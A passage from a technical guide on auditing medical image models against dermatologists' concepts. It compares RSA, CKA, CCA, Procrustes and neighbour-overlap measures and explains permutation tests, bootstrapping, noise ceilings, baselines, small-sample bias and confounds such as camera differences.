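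How the score handles ties can matter when the auditor compares references. A reference for one attribute, such as streaks, contains only the distances 0 and 1, so nearly all its distances are tied. Spearman's correlation gives such coarse references relatively high scores. In the example, streaks alone would score 0.83 and the full checklist 0.93. Rho-a, the average Spearman correlation after breaking ties at random, gives 0.69 and 0.86. The gap is wider because rho-a penalizes a reference for missing distinctions. Tau-a does too, but it takes much longer to compute for thousands of pairs. When the auditor compares several vision models with one fixed reference, ties in the reference affect them all alike, so ordinary Spearman is fine.

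None of these coefficients accounts for the overlap between distances. AB, AC and AD all involve lesion A, so an odd embedding for A shifts all three. Some versions of RSA correct for this, and the correction helped on average, though not in every case, in Schütt's tests on recordings from six visual areas of the mouse brain. Whether Pearson's correlation or an alternative distinguished the areas better also varied by area. For an audit with a checklist, Spearman or rho-a seems the sensible default, mainly because it assumes little about the expert's scale.

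### Centred kernel alignment

The other measures that machine-learning researchers often use to compare representations differ from RSA mainly in which changes to the embeddings leave the result the same. For example, suppose a model gives each of the four lesions a "streaks number", which is 2 for lesions with streaks and 0 for the others, and a "veil number", which is 1 for lesions with a veil and 0 for the others. The embeddings are then A (2, 1), B (2, 0), C (0, 1) and D (0, 0). If the veil number is multiplied by 10, a probe could still read the same attributes from the embeddings, but the veil dominates the distances. Using Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation, the RSA score falls from 0.90 to 0.26.

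Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the numbers in two representations through their covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together across the images. In its linear form,

CKA = Σcov(xₖ, yₗ)² / √(Σcov(xₖ, xₗ)² × Σcov(yₖ, yₗ)²)

where the x's are the model's numbers, the y's are the expert's attributes, and each sum runs over all combinations of k and l. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0.98 for the toy model and 0.48 after the stretch.

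The formula looks unlike RSA, but the two are closely related. For each system, the auditor can subtract the average embedding and make a table K of the products between images, in which Kᵢⱼ multiplies the embeddings of images i and j number by number and adds up the results. With L as the expert's table,

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣLᵢⱼ²)

These products and the Euclidean distances carry the same information, because the squared distance between images i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. CKA therefore compares squared distances after subtracting the average of each row and column. RSA with Pearson's correlation subtracts only one overall average. CKA also includes the diagonal, where each entry is an image's squared distance from the average embedding. A single blurred photograph with an extreme embedding can strongly affect CKA, and using ranks would limit that effect.

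*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains that CKA became popular because it stays the same when all the embeddings are shifted by the same amount, rotated together or multiplied by one constant. The same is true of RSA with Euclidean distances. Neither measure can therefore show whether a concept is encoded in one number of the embedding or spread across hundreds.

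CKA needs coordinates for the expert as well as the model. A checklist supplies them directly. If the auditor has only similarity judgments, they must compute the expert's table from the squared distances, which works properly only if the judgments behave like Euclidean distances. RSA has no such requirement, which is a practical advantage in an audit.

A version of CKA with a radial basis function (RBF) replaces each product with a similarity that falls towards zero as distance grows. This gives more weight to pairs that are close together, and a setting controls how quickly the similarity falls.

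### Canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the model's numbers and the weighted sum of the expert's attributes that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations. Because CCA fits the weights to the data, stretching the veil number doesn't change the toy model's score, which is 1 both times.

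CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change to the embeddings, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. CCA therefore can't distinguish a concept that dominates the embeddings from one that barely affects them. A skin model that mostly separated lesions by lighting could still get a perfect score if its embeddings also encoded each attribute weakly but consistently.

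Fitting a weighted sum of embedding values to the checklist is unreliable when images are scarce. With 100 images and 2,048 numbers per embedding, some weighted sum will nearly always reproduce any 100 values exactly, so even an untrained network would match the checklist perfectly. The auditor needs to use many more images than there are numbers per embedding, reduce the number of dimensions first, or penalise large weights.

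Procrustes distance is easier to picture. It treats each representation as a cloud of points, rotates and reflects one cloud to lie as closely as possible on the other, and measures the remaining gap:

Procrustes distance = the smallest value of √Σ(xᵢₖ − y′ᵢₖ)² over all rotations and reflections, where y′ is the rotated cloud

The auditor first centres the clouds, usually scales them to the same overall size, and, if one has fewer dimensions, pads it with zeros. With this scaling, the distance runs from 0 for a perfect match to about 1.41. It is 0.15 for the toy model and 0.74 after the stretch. Position, rotation and overall size don't affect the distance, so it misses the same differences as CKA. When one cloud has seven dimensions and the other 2,048, much of the model's variation has no counterpart in the checklist, so the distance will probably be large for almost any model.

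### What the measures imply about decoding

RSA and related methods compare the geometry of representations, while a probe tests what a linear classifier can decode from them. Harvey and colleagues show that the two approaches are more closely connected than they look. They start with a target, which is any set of values assigned to the images, such as 1 for lesions with streaks and 0 for the rest. One linear readout predicts the target from the model's embeddings, and another predicts it from the expert's attributes. To measure how well the readouts agree, they multiply the two predictions for each image and add the results.

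A readout can always produce larger predictions by using larger weights, so each readout needs a penalty. Harvey and colleagues average the agreement over targets with equal variance and no correlation between images, which amounts to labelling the images at random. If the penalty is on the size of the weights, the average, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is exactly linear CKA. If it is on the size of the predictions, the result is the average squared canonical correlation.

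This explains the toy model's results. Reading a faint concept takes large weights, so a penalty on weights is larger for faint concepts. Stretching the veil number therefore makes the penalty for reading the veil smaller than the penalty for reading streaks. A penalty on predictions doesn't depend on how faint the concept is.

A high CKA means that readouts from the two representations tend to agree on average over random labellings. Most of those labellings would not interest a dermatologist, so a high score doesn't guarantee agreement on a specific attribute such as streaks. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst targets, and suggest that fixed targets may suit comparisons that test a particular hypothesis. An audit of named concepts is that kind of comparison, so a CKA score for the whole checklist needs a separate check on each attribute.

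Procrustes distance is stricter. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the readouts differ little on average, but readouts can also be similar when the Procrustes distance is large. When each representation has a total size of 1, the average squared difference between readouts, D, satisfies

P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R

P is the Procrustes distance, and R measures how many dimensions the difference between the two representations is spread over. If P is 1, D lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when R is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 when R is 50. A difference of the same size hardly affects a typical readout when it is spread over many dimensions.

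These results concern linear readouts fitted to the same images that the auditor is comparing. They don't show how well the readouts would do on new images, or that the network uses the concept.

### Overlap of nearest neighbours

Neighbour overlap uses only the closest pairs of images, whereas the measures so far use every pair, including the many that are far apart. The auditor finds each image's k nearest neighbours in each system, calculates the share that the two lists have in common, and averages that share over all the images. With k set to 1, the toy model agrees with the expert on the nearest neighbour of all four lesions before the stretch and of none after it.

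The number of neighbours, k, has to suit the number of images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set k to 0.4% of the images, which is 10 for a set of 2,500. With this k, two random lists would share 0.4% of their neighbours on average. If the reference is an expert's checklist, dozens of lesions may have identical profiles and tie for nearest. The auditor then has to break ties at random and average over many attempts, or use a more detailed reference.

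The overlap depends only on which images are in each image's list of neighbours. All the melanomas could move from one side of the model's space to the other without changing the score, as long as each lesion kept its neighbours. Neighbour overlap therefore can't show whether broad groups of diagnoses are arranged as an expert would arrange them. It suits audits of systems that retrieve similar past cases for a doctor, since those systems use only the nearest images.

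*Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (Lin, 2023) describes an intermediate method that transforms the distances before comparing them. Distances below a lower threshold become 0, those above an upper threshold become 1, and those in between are scaled linearly between 0 and 1. If the two thresholds are equal, the comparison uses only whether two images are neighbours. If the thresholds are set at the smallest and largest distances, the result is close to ordinary RSA.

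Lin's illustration uses points along a figure eight whose line either crosses itself or passes just above itself without touching. The ordinary RDMs for the two versions are nearly the same, but the thresholded RDMs show the difference. In tests on neural networks, thresholded distances identified which layer the data came from about as accurately as distances that kept more of the geometry. Thresholding could suit checklists, where a distance of 1 covers everything from fairly different lesions to completely unrelated ones, though the auditor would also have to justify the two thresholds.

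### RSA with fitted weights

Ordinary RSA uses the model's distances unchanged. A weighted version gives each number in the embedding its own weight, just as the reference space can weight each attribute. The auditor chooses the non-negative weights that make the model's squared distances best match the expert's. In the stretched toy model, a weight of 0.5 on the streaks number and 0.01 on the veil number makes the squared distance equal the number of attributes on which two lesions differ, and the RSA score returns to 0.90.

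With 2,048 weights to adjust, a good fit on the images used to set them proves very little, so the auditor has to fit the weights on some images and calculate the score on others. The split must be by image, because splitting by pair would leave the same lesions in both sets. With 100 images in five groups, each round fits the weights on 80 images and tests them on the 190 pairs among the other 20. After all five rounds, the auditor has tested only 950 of the 4,950 pairs. Schütt notes that the result also depends on how the images are grouped, so the procedure is worth repeating with different random splits.

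Neuroscientists have good reason to fit weights, because a brain scan blurs and samples the underlying activity in ways that nobody knows exactly, and weights can compensate. In simulations where Schütt knew which layer of a network had produced the data, analyses that ignored this kind of averaging systematically picked the wrong layer. An auditor doesn't have this measurement problem because they can read every number in the embedding directly.

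With fitted weights, the score measures whether the model's distances could match the expert's after some adjustment, which is closer to what a probe tests. Stretching or shrinking individual numbers in the embeddings no longer affects the score, so it can't show how prominent a concept is in the model's own geometry. Rotating the embeddings can still change the score, because each weight applies to one number. The network's later layers also apply their own weights, which may differ from the auditor's. The unweighted score should therefore come first, and a much higher weighted score would suggest that the concept is present but faint.

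The table puts the measures side by side.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | What it misses | Toy model, before and after the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean and Spearman | Shift, rotation, overall scaling, any change that keeps the order of the distances | Which numbers carry a concept, and how much larger one distance is than another | 0.90, 0.26 |
| RSA, cosine and Spearman | Rotation, rescaling any single embedding, any change that keeps the order of the distances | Differences in the overall size of embeddings | Undefined, since D is all zeros |
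| Linear CKA | Shift, rotation, overall scaling | Which numbers carry a concept | 0.98, 0.48 |
| CCA | Shift and any invertible linear change | How prominent a concept is | 1, 1 |
| Procrustes distance (lower is closer) | Shift, rotation, overall scaling after normalising | Which numbers carry a concept | 0.15, 0.74 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 1 | Anything that keeps the nearest neighbours | The arrangement of distant images | 4 of 4, 0 of 4 |
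| RSA with fitted weights | Shift, rescaling each number separately | How prominent a concept is | 0.90, 0.90 |

### When the measures disagree

Raw values from different measures aren't comparable. Chanda and Madiraju compared one group of pathology models on the same images at 20× magnification and reported an average of 0.485 for RSA, 0.498 for linear CKA and 0.779 for a weighted form of CCA. A reader might infer much closer agreement from the CCA figure alone than from the RSA figure alone.

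Measures can also disagree about which models are most alike, which is harder to explain as a difference of scale. Chanda and Madiraju used several measures to compare every pair of six models that produce embeddings of whole slides. Linear CKA's ordering of the pairs correlated at 0.996 with that of a nonlinear version of CKA, but at only 0.129 with that of weighted CCA. CCA is least reliable when there are few slides compared with the number of dimensions, as there were here, so Chanda and Madiraju give more weight to the other measures.

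Scarce data doesn't explain every disagreement between similarity measures. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ranked all 153 pairs of 18 public medical models by neighbour overlap, linear CKA, RBF CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance. They did this for five types of medical image, with 2,500 images of each. The correlation between the neighbour-overlap ranking and the others ranged from −0.02 to 0.87, depending on the measure and the type of image. At the bottom of that range, neighbour overlap can't be used to predict which pairs are most similar by the other measure. A version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours gave almost the same ranking as neighbour overlap, with correlations from 0.97 to 0.995.

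The split seems to be largely between local and global measures. With 2,500 images there are about 3.1 million pairs. Pairs of an image and one of its ten nearest neighbours make up less than 1% of these, so RSA depends mostly on the rest. Two models can match on which X-rays are nearly identical and differ on how similar the other pairs are, or the reverse.

These comparisons were between models, so they don't show how much the choice of measure would change an audit against an expert reference. They do show that relying on one measure without a reason is risky, and that computing several and reporting only the highest score is riskier. The auditor should choose the main measure based on what the model is for, before seeing any results, and report the others alongside it. A low RSA score with high neighbour overlap would suggest that the model groups similar lesions as the expert does but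 arranges the groups differently, which might be acceptable for a tool that retrieves similar cases.

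## Judging whether a score is large

An auditor has to judge an RSA score by comparing it with chance, with the agreement among experts and with simpler models, because no fixed value separates a good score from a poor one. A score of 0.30 would be high if two dermatologists' tables correlated at only 0.35, but unimpressive if a network with random weights scored 0.28 on the same images.

### Why the usual p-value is wrong

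A p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the observed one if the model's distances had nothing to do with the expert's. Statistical software will calculate a p-value for any correlation, but the calculation is valid only if the data points are independent, and distances that involve the same image aren't. With 100 images, each image contributes to 99 of the 4,950 distances. Treating all 4,950 as independent gives even a score of 0.03 a p-value of about 0.02.

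The permutation test solves this by shuffling the images instead of the distances. The auditor keeps the model's RDM fixed, randomly reassigns the image labels in the expert's RDM, and recalculates the score. Whole rows and columns move together, so the shuffled RDM keeps its internal structure but no longer matches each lesion's embedding with that lesion's expert description. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the original labelling.

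The four lesions that scored 0.93 earlier can be relabelled in 24 ways. Two of these reach 0.93, the original labelling and the one that swaps A with C and B with D, which leaves the expert's table unchanged. The p-value is therefore 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold despite the high score. No model could have got a lower p-value with these four lesions. The ordinary formula wrongly treats the six distances as independent and gives 0.004. Shuffling the six distances individually is also a mistake, and gives 0.017.

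With 100 images there are far too many relabellings to try, so the auditor uses a random sample of them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the formula for this case:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The extra 1 counts the real labelling, so the p-value cannot be zero. With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible value is about 0.0001. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 shuffles to compare descriptions of 205 neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, with neurons instead of images as the items in the tables. The table based on neural activity correlated at 0.52 with one based on image embeddings, while at least 95% of the shuffled scores were 0.020 or lower.

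The test assumes that, if the model and the expert were unrelated, every relabelling would be equally likely. This assumption fails if the test set contains several photographs of each patient, or if half the images come from a hospital with a different camera. With two hospitals, the auditor can shuffle labels separately within each one, so that every shuffled table keeps the difference between cameras.

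### Generalising to new images and new experts

A permutation test checks only whether the two tables are related at all. The auditor can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the score would change if the audit were repeated. The bootstrap treats the existing data as a stand-in for the population it came from.

To bootstrap over images, the auditor draws 100 images at random from the 100 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some images appear several times and about 37 don't appear. The auditor calculates the score for this new set and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of those scores estimates the uncertainty. About 50 of the 4,950 pairs in each set will pair an image with a copy of itself. The auditor should leave these out, since their zero distances would inflate the score just as the diagonal would.

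The auditor can resample experts in the same way, or resample both. The choice determines how far the result generalises.

| What the auditor resamples | Where the result should hold |
|---|---|
| Images | New images of the same kind, judged by the same experts |
| Experts | The same images, judged by other experts of the same kind |
| Both | New images judged by new experts |

Most audits need to resample at least the images, because the clinic will use the model on new patients. Schütt simulated experiments comparing two models that performed equally well over 1,000 images, but each experiment used only a small random sample of those images. Tests that accounted only for variation between people should have found a false difference 5% of the time, but with 40 simulated people they found one 60% of the time. Adding people made this worse, because it more precisely measured a difference that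 existed only on the sampled images.

Resampling images and experts together has a complication. Part of the variation comes from neither factor alone, for example when one expert slips on one image. A bootstrap over images includes this noise once, and so does a bootstrap over experts, but a bootstrap over both includes it three times. Schütt's correction combines the three estimates of variance:

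corrected variance = 2 × (images only + experts only) − both together

Suppose images contribute a variance of 4, experts 1 and noise 2, for a true total of 7. The three bootstraps then give 6, 3 and 11, and the formula gives 2 × (6 + 3) − 11 = 7. The exact formula also adjusts slightly for the numbers of images and experts.

In Schütt's simulations, these estimates were accurate with at least 40 images and 20 people. The bootstrap overstated the uncertainty when there were fewer images, which is at least cautious, but understated it when there were very few people. Few audits have 20 specialists, and with three it's probably better to report a score for each and claim nothing about dermatologists in general.

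The bootstrap also can't correct for an unrepresentative test set. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a larger sample reduces the random sampling error in CKA but does not remove the error from biased sampling. If a hospital archive has too many advanced melanomas, adding thousands more images from it will give a precise score for the wrong mix of patients.

To compare two models, the auditor should score both on each resampled set and calculate the difference. A set with many easy images will often raise both scores, so the difference can vary much less between sets than either score does.

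### The noise ceiling

Experts disagree, so even a perfect model of how dermatologists see lesions couldn't match every dermatologist's table. The noise ceiling estimates the highest average score that any model could reach. Schütt calculates upper and lower bounds for it using the method in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014).

For the upper bound, the auditor correlates each expert's RDM with the average of all the experts' RDMs, then averages these correlations. For the lower bound, the auditor does the same but leaves each expert's own RDM out of the average it is compared with. If the score is Spearman's correlation, the auditor first converts each expert's distances to ranks, so that someone who uses the whole rating scale doesn't outweigh someone who stays near the middle.

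Here are invented ranks from three dermatologists for four lesions.

| Pair | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| AC | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| AD | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4.67 |
| BC | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5.33 |
| BD | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
| CD | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |

The dermatologists' ranks correlate with the average column at 0.96, 0.86 and 0.88, and the mean of these, 0.90, is the upper bound. It is too high because the average column includes each dermatologist's own ranks. The lower bound is 0.78, the mean of each dermatologist's correlation with the average of the other two (0.91, 0.69 and 0.73). Two people are a noisy substitute for the whole profession, so this bound is too low. A perfect model should score between the two bounds, and the gap narrows as the auditor adds experts.

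The auditor has to score the model the same way, by correlating it with each expert separately and averaging the results. A model whose ranks exactly match the first dermatologist's would score 1, 0.77 and 0.83, which average 0.87. Correlating the model with the average column instead would give 0.96, which would appear to exceed the ceiling.

Some researchers divide the score by the ceiling to get a percentage. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* instead plots the ceiling next to the models' scores. This seems better, because dividing a score of 0.20 by a ceiling of 0.25 gives 80%, which sounds like strong agreement even though the experts barely agree with one another.

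A model that reaches the ceiling may still lack features that experts use. According to Schütt, reaching it means only that the auditor can't reject the model with the available data and would need more to find any remaining faults. Careless ratings lower the ceiling and make it easier to reach. The ceiling also applies only to the images and concepts in the audit. A rare sign separates few pairs of lesions, so ignoring it might lower a model's score by less than the experts' disagreements already do. If dermatologists look at something that isn't on the checklist, a model that leaves it out doesn't score any lower.

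A taxonomy, or a checklist that experts completed together, produces only one RDM, so the auditor can't estimate a ceiling from it. The auditor can estimate a ceiling by asking several experts to complete the checklist independently, even if only for some of the images.

### Baselines

A score above chance is easy to get, since even very different systems tend to have positively correlated RDMs. Schütt warns against the "single-model-significance fallacy" of treating such a score as evidence for a particular model. The auditor should therefore run at least three simpler systems through the same steps, with the same images and distance measure.

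- Raw pixels. The auditor treats each image as a list of its pixel values, which is 150,528 numbers for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Distances between these lists reflect brightness, overall colour, and the size and position of the lesion.
- An untrained network with the same architecture. Its weights are random, but its layers still combine neighbouring pixels, so similar images tend to get similar embeddings. The score depends on the random weights, so the auditor should try several sets of them.
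- A network trained on everyday images. It has learned general features such as edges and textures, but nobody trained it to diagnose lesions.

Suppose pixels score 0.08, the untrained network 0.11, the everyday network 0.27 and the skin model 0.30, with a noise ceiling of 0.45 to 0.55. Training on images of any kind seems to account for most of the skin model's agreement with dermatologists, and training on lesions for only 0.03. A bootstrap might show that this difference could easily be zero. The everyday network's score therefore undercuts a claim that the skin model learned dermatologists' concepts from its medical training. The skin model's agreement can still be real, since colour and texture matter to dermatologists too.

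A model can score above all three baselines without encoding the expert concept. A skin model, for example, can do so by learning to recognise surgical ink during training, so the auditor still needs to test suspected confounds directly.

### Significance and size

*Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) shows that a tiny p-value can mean little. Fang trained a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next in an environment, on an agent moving at random around a simple grid. Fang then sampled 500 states, which make 124,750 pairs, and tested whether states in which the agent faced the same direction had similar embeddings.

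The scores for direction ranged from 0.035 to 0.074 during training. Fang reports a p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for the smallest of these. An encoder with random weights scored 0.029, and the same calculation would give it a p-value below 10⁻²³. Both p-values are far too small because the calculation treats all the pairs as independent. But even with a correct test, a score of 0.03 would be significant given enough images. Comparing the trained network with the random one is more useful. The trained network finished at 0.035, just 0.006 higher.

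Fang warns against reading this significance as a large effect, and relies instead on the result for the agent's position. The score for position averaged 0.144 over three training runs, about five times the random encoder's 0.029. This gap is much more convincing, though a correlation of 0.144 still accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the ranks. Fang uses 0.029 as the baseline for both direction and position, but a random encoder will usually score differently against different references, so an auditor should calculate a baseline for each one.

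The coarse reference can explain only a small part of the shortfall in direction scores that Fang attributes to it. The reference records only whether two directions match, and the resulting ties limit the score, but a model could still reach about 0.75 if the four directions were equally common.

Probes need the same baselines. A probe predicted the agent's direction from the trained embeddings with 64.7% accuracy. That is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but only 10 points above the 54.7% that a probe reached on the random encoder's embeddings.

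### Few images and many dimensions

Some measures give high scores to completely unrelated data when there are few images and many numbers in each embedding. The standard version of linear CKA is the best-known case. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for its value when both representations contain only independent random numbers. With N images and embeddings of P₁ and P₂ numbers, it simplifies to:

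CKA ≈ √(P₁ / (P₁ + N + 1)) × √(P₂ / (P₂ + N + 1))

| Images | Random embeddings of 2,048 and 768 numbers | Random embedding of 2,048 numbers and random seven-item checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

An auditor with 100 images could therefore get a CKA of 0.25 from a model whose embeddings are unrelated to the checklist. The bias should usually be smaller for real embeddings, because their dimensions are correlated and so behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

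The bias in linear CKA comes from the diagonal of the two tables, where every entry is positive whether or not the representations are related. An RSA score that leaves out the diagonal averages exactly zero over all possible relabellings of the images, so it avoids this bias. Small samples still make individual RSA scores less reliable, because chance scores spread further from zero.

Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA that removes the diagonal's contribution. They compared two image networks with fMRI and MEG brain recordings from people looking at the same photographs. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the photographs lowered standard CKA only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was about zero for all the shuffled data. With the correct matching, debiased CKA was slightly positive for fMRI and still about zero for MEG, whereas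 standard CKA would have suggested that the networks resembled both types of recording.

Later work supports the correction but also shows its limits. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 for 25,000 samples after shuffling. However, *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased. Debiasing corrects the quantities that go into CKA, but CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally still biased. The paper proposes a related distance that does have an unbiased estimator.

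Using only part of an embedding can cause the opposite error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a CKA estimate corrected only for the number of images is too low when researchers record too few neurons. An auditor can avoid this by using all 2,048 numbers instead of a random subset.

Debiased CKA may still vary with the choice of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared models on increasingly large sets of everyday photographs. Most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 images, but one that gave most weight to close neighbours needed 30,000. Specialists can't rate that many, so an expert audit has to report how uncertain its score is.

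Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. The auditor shuffles the images many times, as in a permutation test, and finds the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The correction sets scores below the threshold to zero and rescales the rest so that a perfect score is still 1. If the threshold is 0.27, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or 0.18.

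The same method can correct for choosing the best layer. If an auditor tests 12 layers that are unrelated to the concept at the 5% level, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The auditor therefore scores all 12 layers after each shuffle and keeps the highest score. The best score from the unshuffled data then has to exceed 95% of these highest scores.

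Gröger and colleagues' correction sets zero at the score expected from unrelated data. Raw pixels and untrained networks can still score above zero after the correction, so the auditor should apply it to these baselines as well as to the model.

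## Separating the concept from what varies with it

A model can outscore raw pixels and an untrained network because it has learned something that merely accompanies the expert's concept in the test images. Suppose clinic 1 treats referred cancer patients, clinic 2 does routine mole checks, and the two use different cameras. Most of the melanomas then come from clinic 1, and a model that sorts images by camera will put most of them close together without representing anything about lesions. The camera is a confound, a property that varies along with the concept and could produce the same distances. (In pathology, the stain and scanner behind each slide can have the same effect.)

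We can calculate how well a model that distinguishes images only by camera would score on 50 melanomas and 50 moles. The expert's distance is 0 for two lesions with the same diagnosis and 1 otherwise, and the model's distance is 0 for two images from the same camera and 1 otherwise.

| Share of melanomas from clinic 1, and of moles from clinic 2 | RSA score of the camera model |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.01 |
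| 60% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The score is roughly the square of the correlation between diagnosis and clinic across the images, so imbalance does little harm unless it is strong. When 90% of the images follow the pattern, the only exceptions are five melanomas from clinic 2 and five moles from clinic 1. Diagnosis and camera predict opposite distances only for the 900 pairs, out of 4,950, that include exactly one of these ten images. The other 4,050 pairs fit both explanations equally well.

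### The mimic and modulation effects

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, examined this problem in four studies. The simplest uses points on a plane, each standing for an object described by two numbers. Two systems have known formulas for how similar they make any two objects x and y. The first uses the radial-basis similarity:

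radial-basis similarity = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The second uses the cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance.

The radial-basis similarity depends only on the straight-line distance between the points, ‖x − y‖, and σ controls how quickly the similarity falls as that distance grows. The cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the points as seen from the origin. Using the radial-basis similarity amounts to placing the objects in a space with infinitely many dimensions, while the cosine similarity places them on a circle.

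In one dataset, 50 birds cluster around the point (1, 8) and 50 bicycles around (8, 1). The centres of the clusters are 9.9 units apart and differ in direction by about 76 degrees, so a system that uses distance and one that uses cosine similarity both separate birds from bicycles, and their tables of similarities correlate strongly. In another dataset, dogs cluster around (1, 1) and aeroplanes around (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the cosine system cannot separate the two groups, and the correlation between the tables is low.

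The paper describes a mimic effect, in which systems that process their inputs in very different ways end up with similar distances. It also describes a modulation effect, in which two different systems have similar distances on one set of inputs and dissimilar distances on another. An auditor who had only the birds and bicycles would see the mimic effect and could easily mistake it for a real similarity.

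In the second study, the researchers trained a copy of VGG-16, an image network, to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one pixel altered, whose position revealed the category. These copies learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying perfectly with it and near chance without it, while the normally trained network did not use it.

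In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.90 with the distances between the categories in the normal network. On images containing the pixel, networks trained this way had RSA scores with the normal network close to the noise ceiling, about as high as the scores between two normally trained networks. When the positions were unrelated to the normal network's distances, the scores were much lower, although the pixel identified the category just as well. This difference is evidence against the possibility that all the networks had learned similar features and differed only in their final classifier, because the pixel's position would then have made little difference. However, the test used favourable images, the five from each category whose embeddings were most typical of it.

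The third study compared networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, in two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. The confound was a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels, placed so that the distances between its positions in different images followed the distances between the monkeys' IT responses. Networks trained from scratch to read only the patch matched the monkeys' distances as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, gives a p-value of 0.384 for the difference. It also reports that the patch networks scored higher than the ordinary ones when the researchers compared individual images instead of category averages.

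In both of these studies, the researchers fitted the confound to the target's distances, a match that would be a strange coincidence in real data. The fourth study avoided this by placing the pixels without using brain data. Its images came from six categories that form a tree, in which animate things divide into humans and animals, and each of those into faces and bodies. The researchers placed pixels close together in the image for categories that were close together in the tree. Networks that used these pixels matched distances in human IT about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs (p = 0.647 for the difference), while networks trained with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse.

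Any property whose distances follow the tree could produce the score, and colour, texture and background may all do so to some extent. The fourth study is the most relevant to auditing because a taxonomy of diagnoses is also a tree. A model could match it through any property that is more alike in related diseases than in unrelated ones.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that wrongly inferring a shared mechanism from a high score is "not just possible but also probable". "Probable" goes further than their evidence, because they themselves introduced every confound in the image studies. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether confounds produced the agreement in published work.

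*Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) provides some evidence of natural confounds. Malhotra and Bowers used the same monkey data to test which parts of the photographs allowed networks to predict IT activity, and found that a good proportion of the networks' success came from the backgrounds instead of the objects. They measured how well networks predict neural activity, whereas RSA measures how well distances match, so this is only indirect evidence about RSA. Published scores do vary with the images, as expected from the modulation effect. Dujmović and colleagues cite work in which correlations between networks and human visual cortex ranged from near the noise ceiling to zero, depending on the pictures people saw.

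### What RSA's defenders say

The main arguments for RSA were made before this critique. Schütt describes the full table of distances as a generalisation of probing. A single linear probe gives one readout of the embeddings, while the distances capture what any linear readout could extract, provided the noise is equal in all directions. In an article that Dujmović and colleagues discuss, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen similarly argue that later stages of the brain may respond to the geometry regardless of which neurons carry it.

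Dujmović and colleagues agree that it's useful to ignore which neurons carry the information, but they object that the distances also hide which properties of the images produced them. That is a serious problem for an auditor, who wants to know whether two lesions have similar representations because both have a blue-whitish veil or because both photographs have a blue tint.

Another defence comes from holism, the view that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. On this view, two systems with the same distances represent the same things by definition. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts a 1990s debate in which Fodor and Lepore objected to a similar idea. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another might represent it as small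 in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people clearly think of it differently. Holists could accept this and still say that the spaces match, but that wouldn't be enough for an auditor, because a clinic needs to know whether the model's dimensions are streaks and veils or ink and lighting. Holism also doesn't remove the modulation effect, since the match between two systems would still depend on the images chosen.

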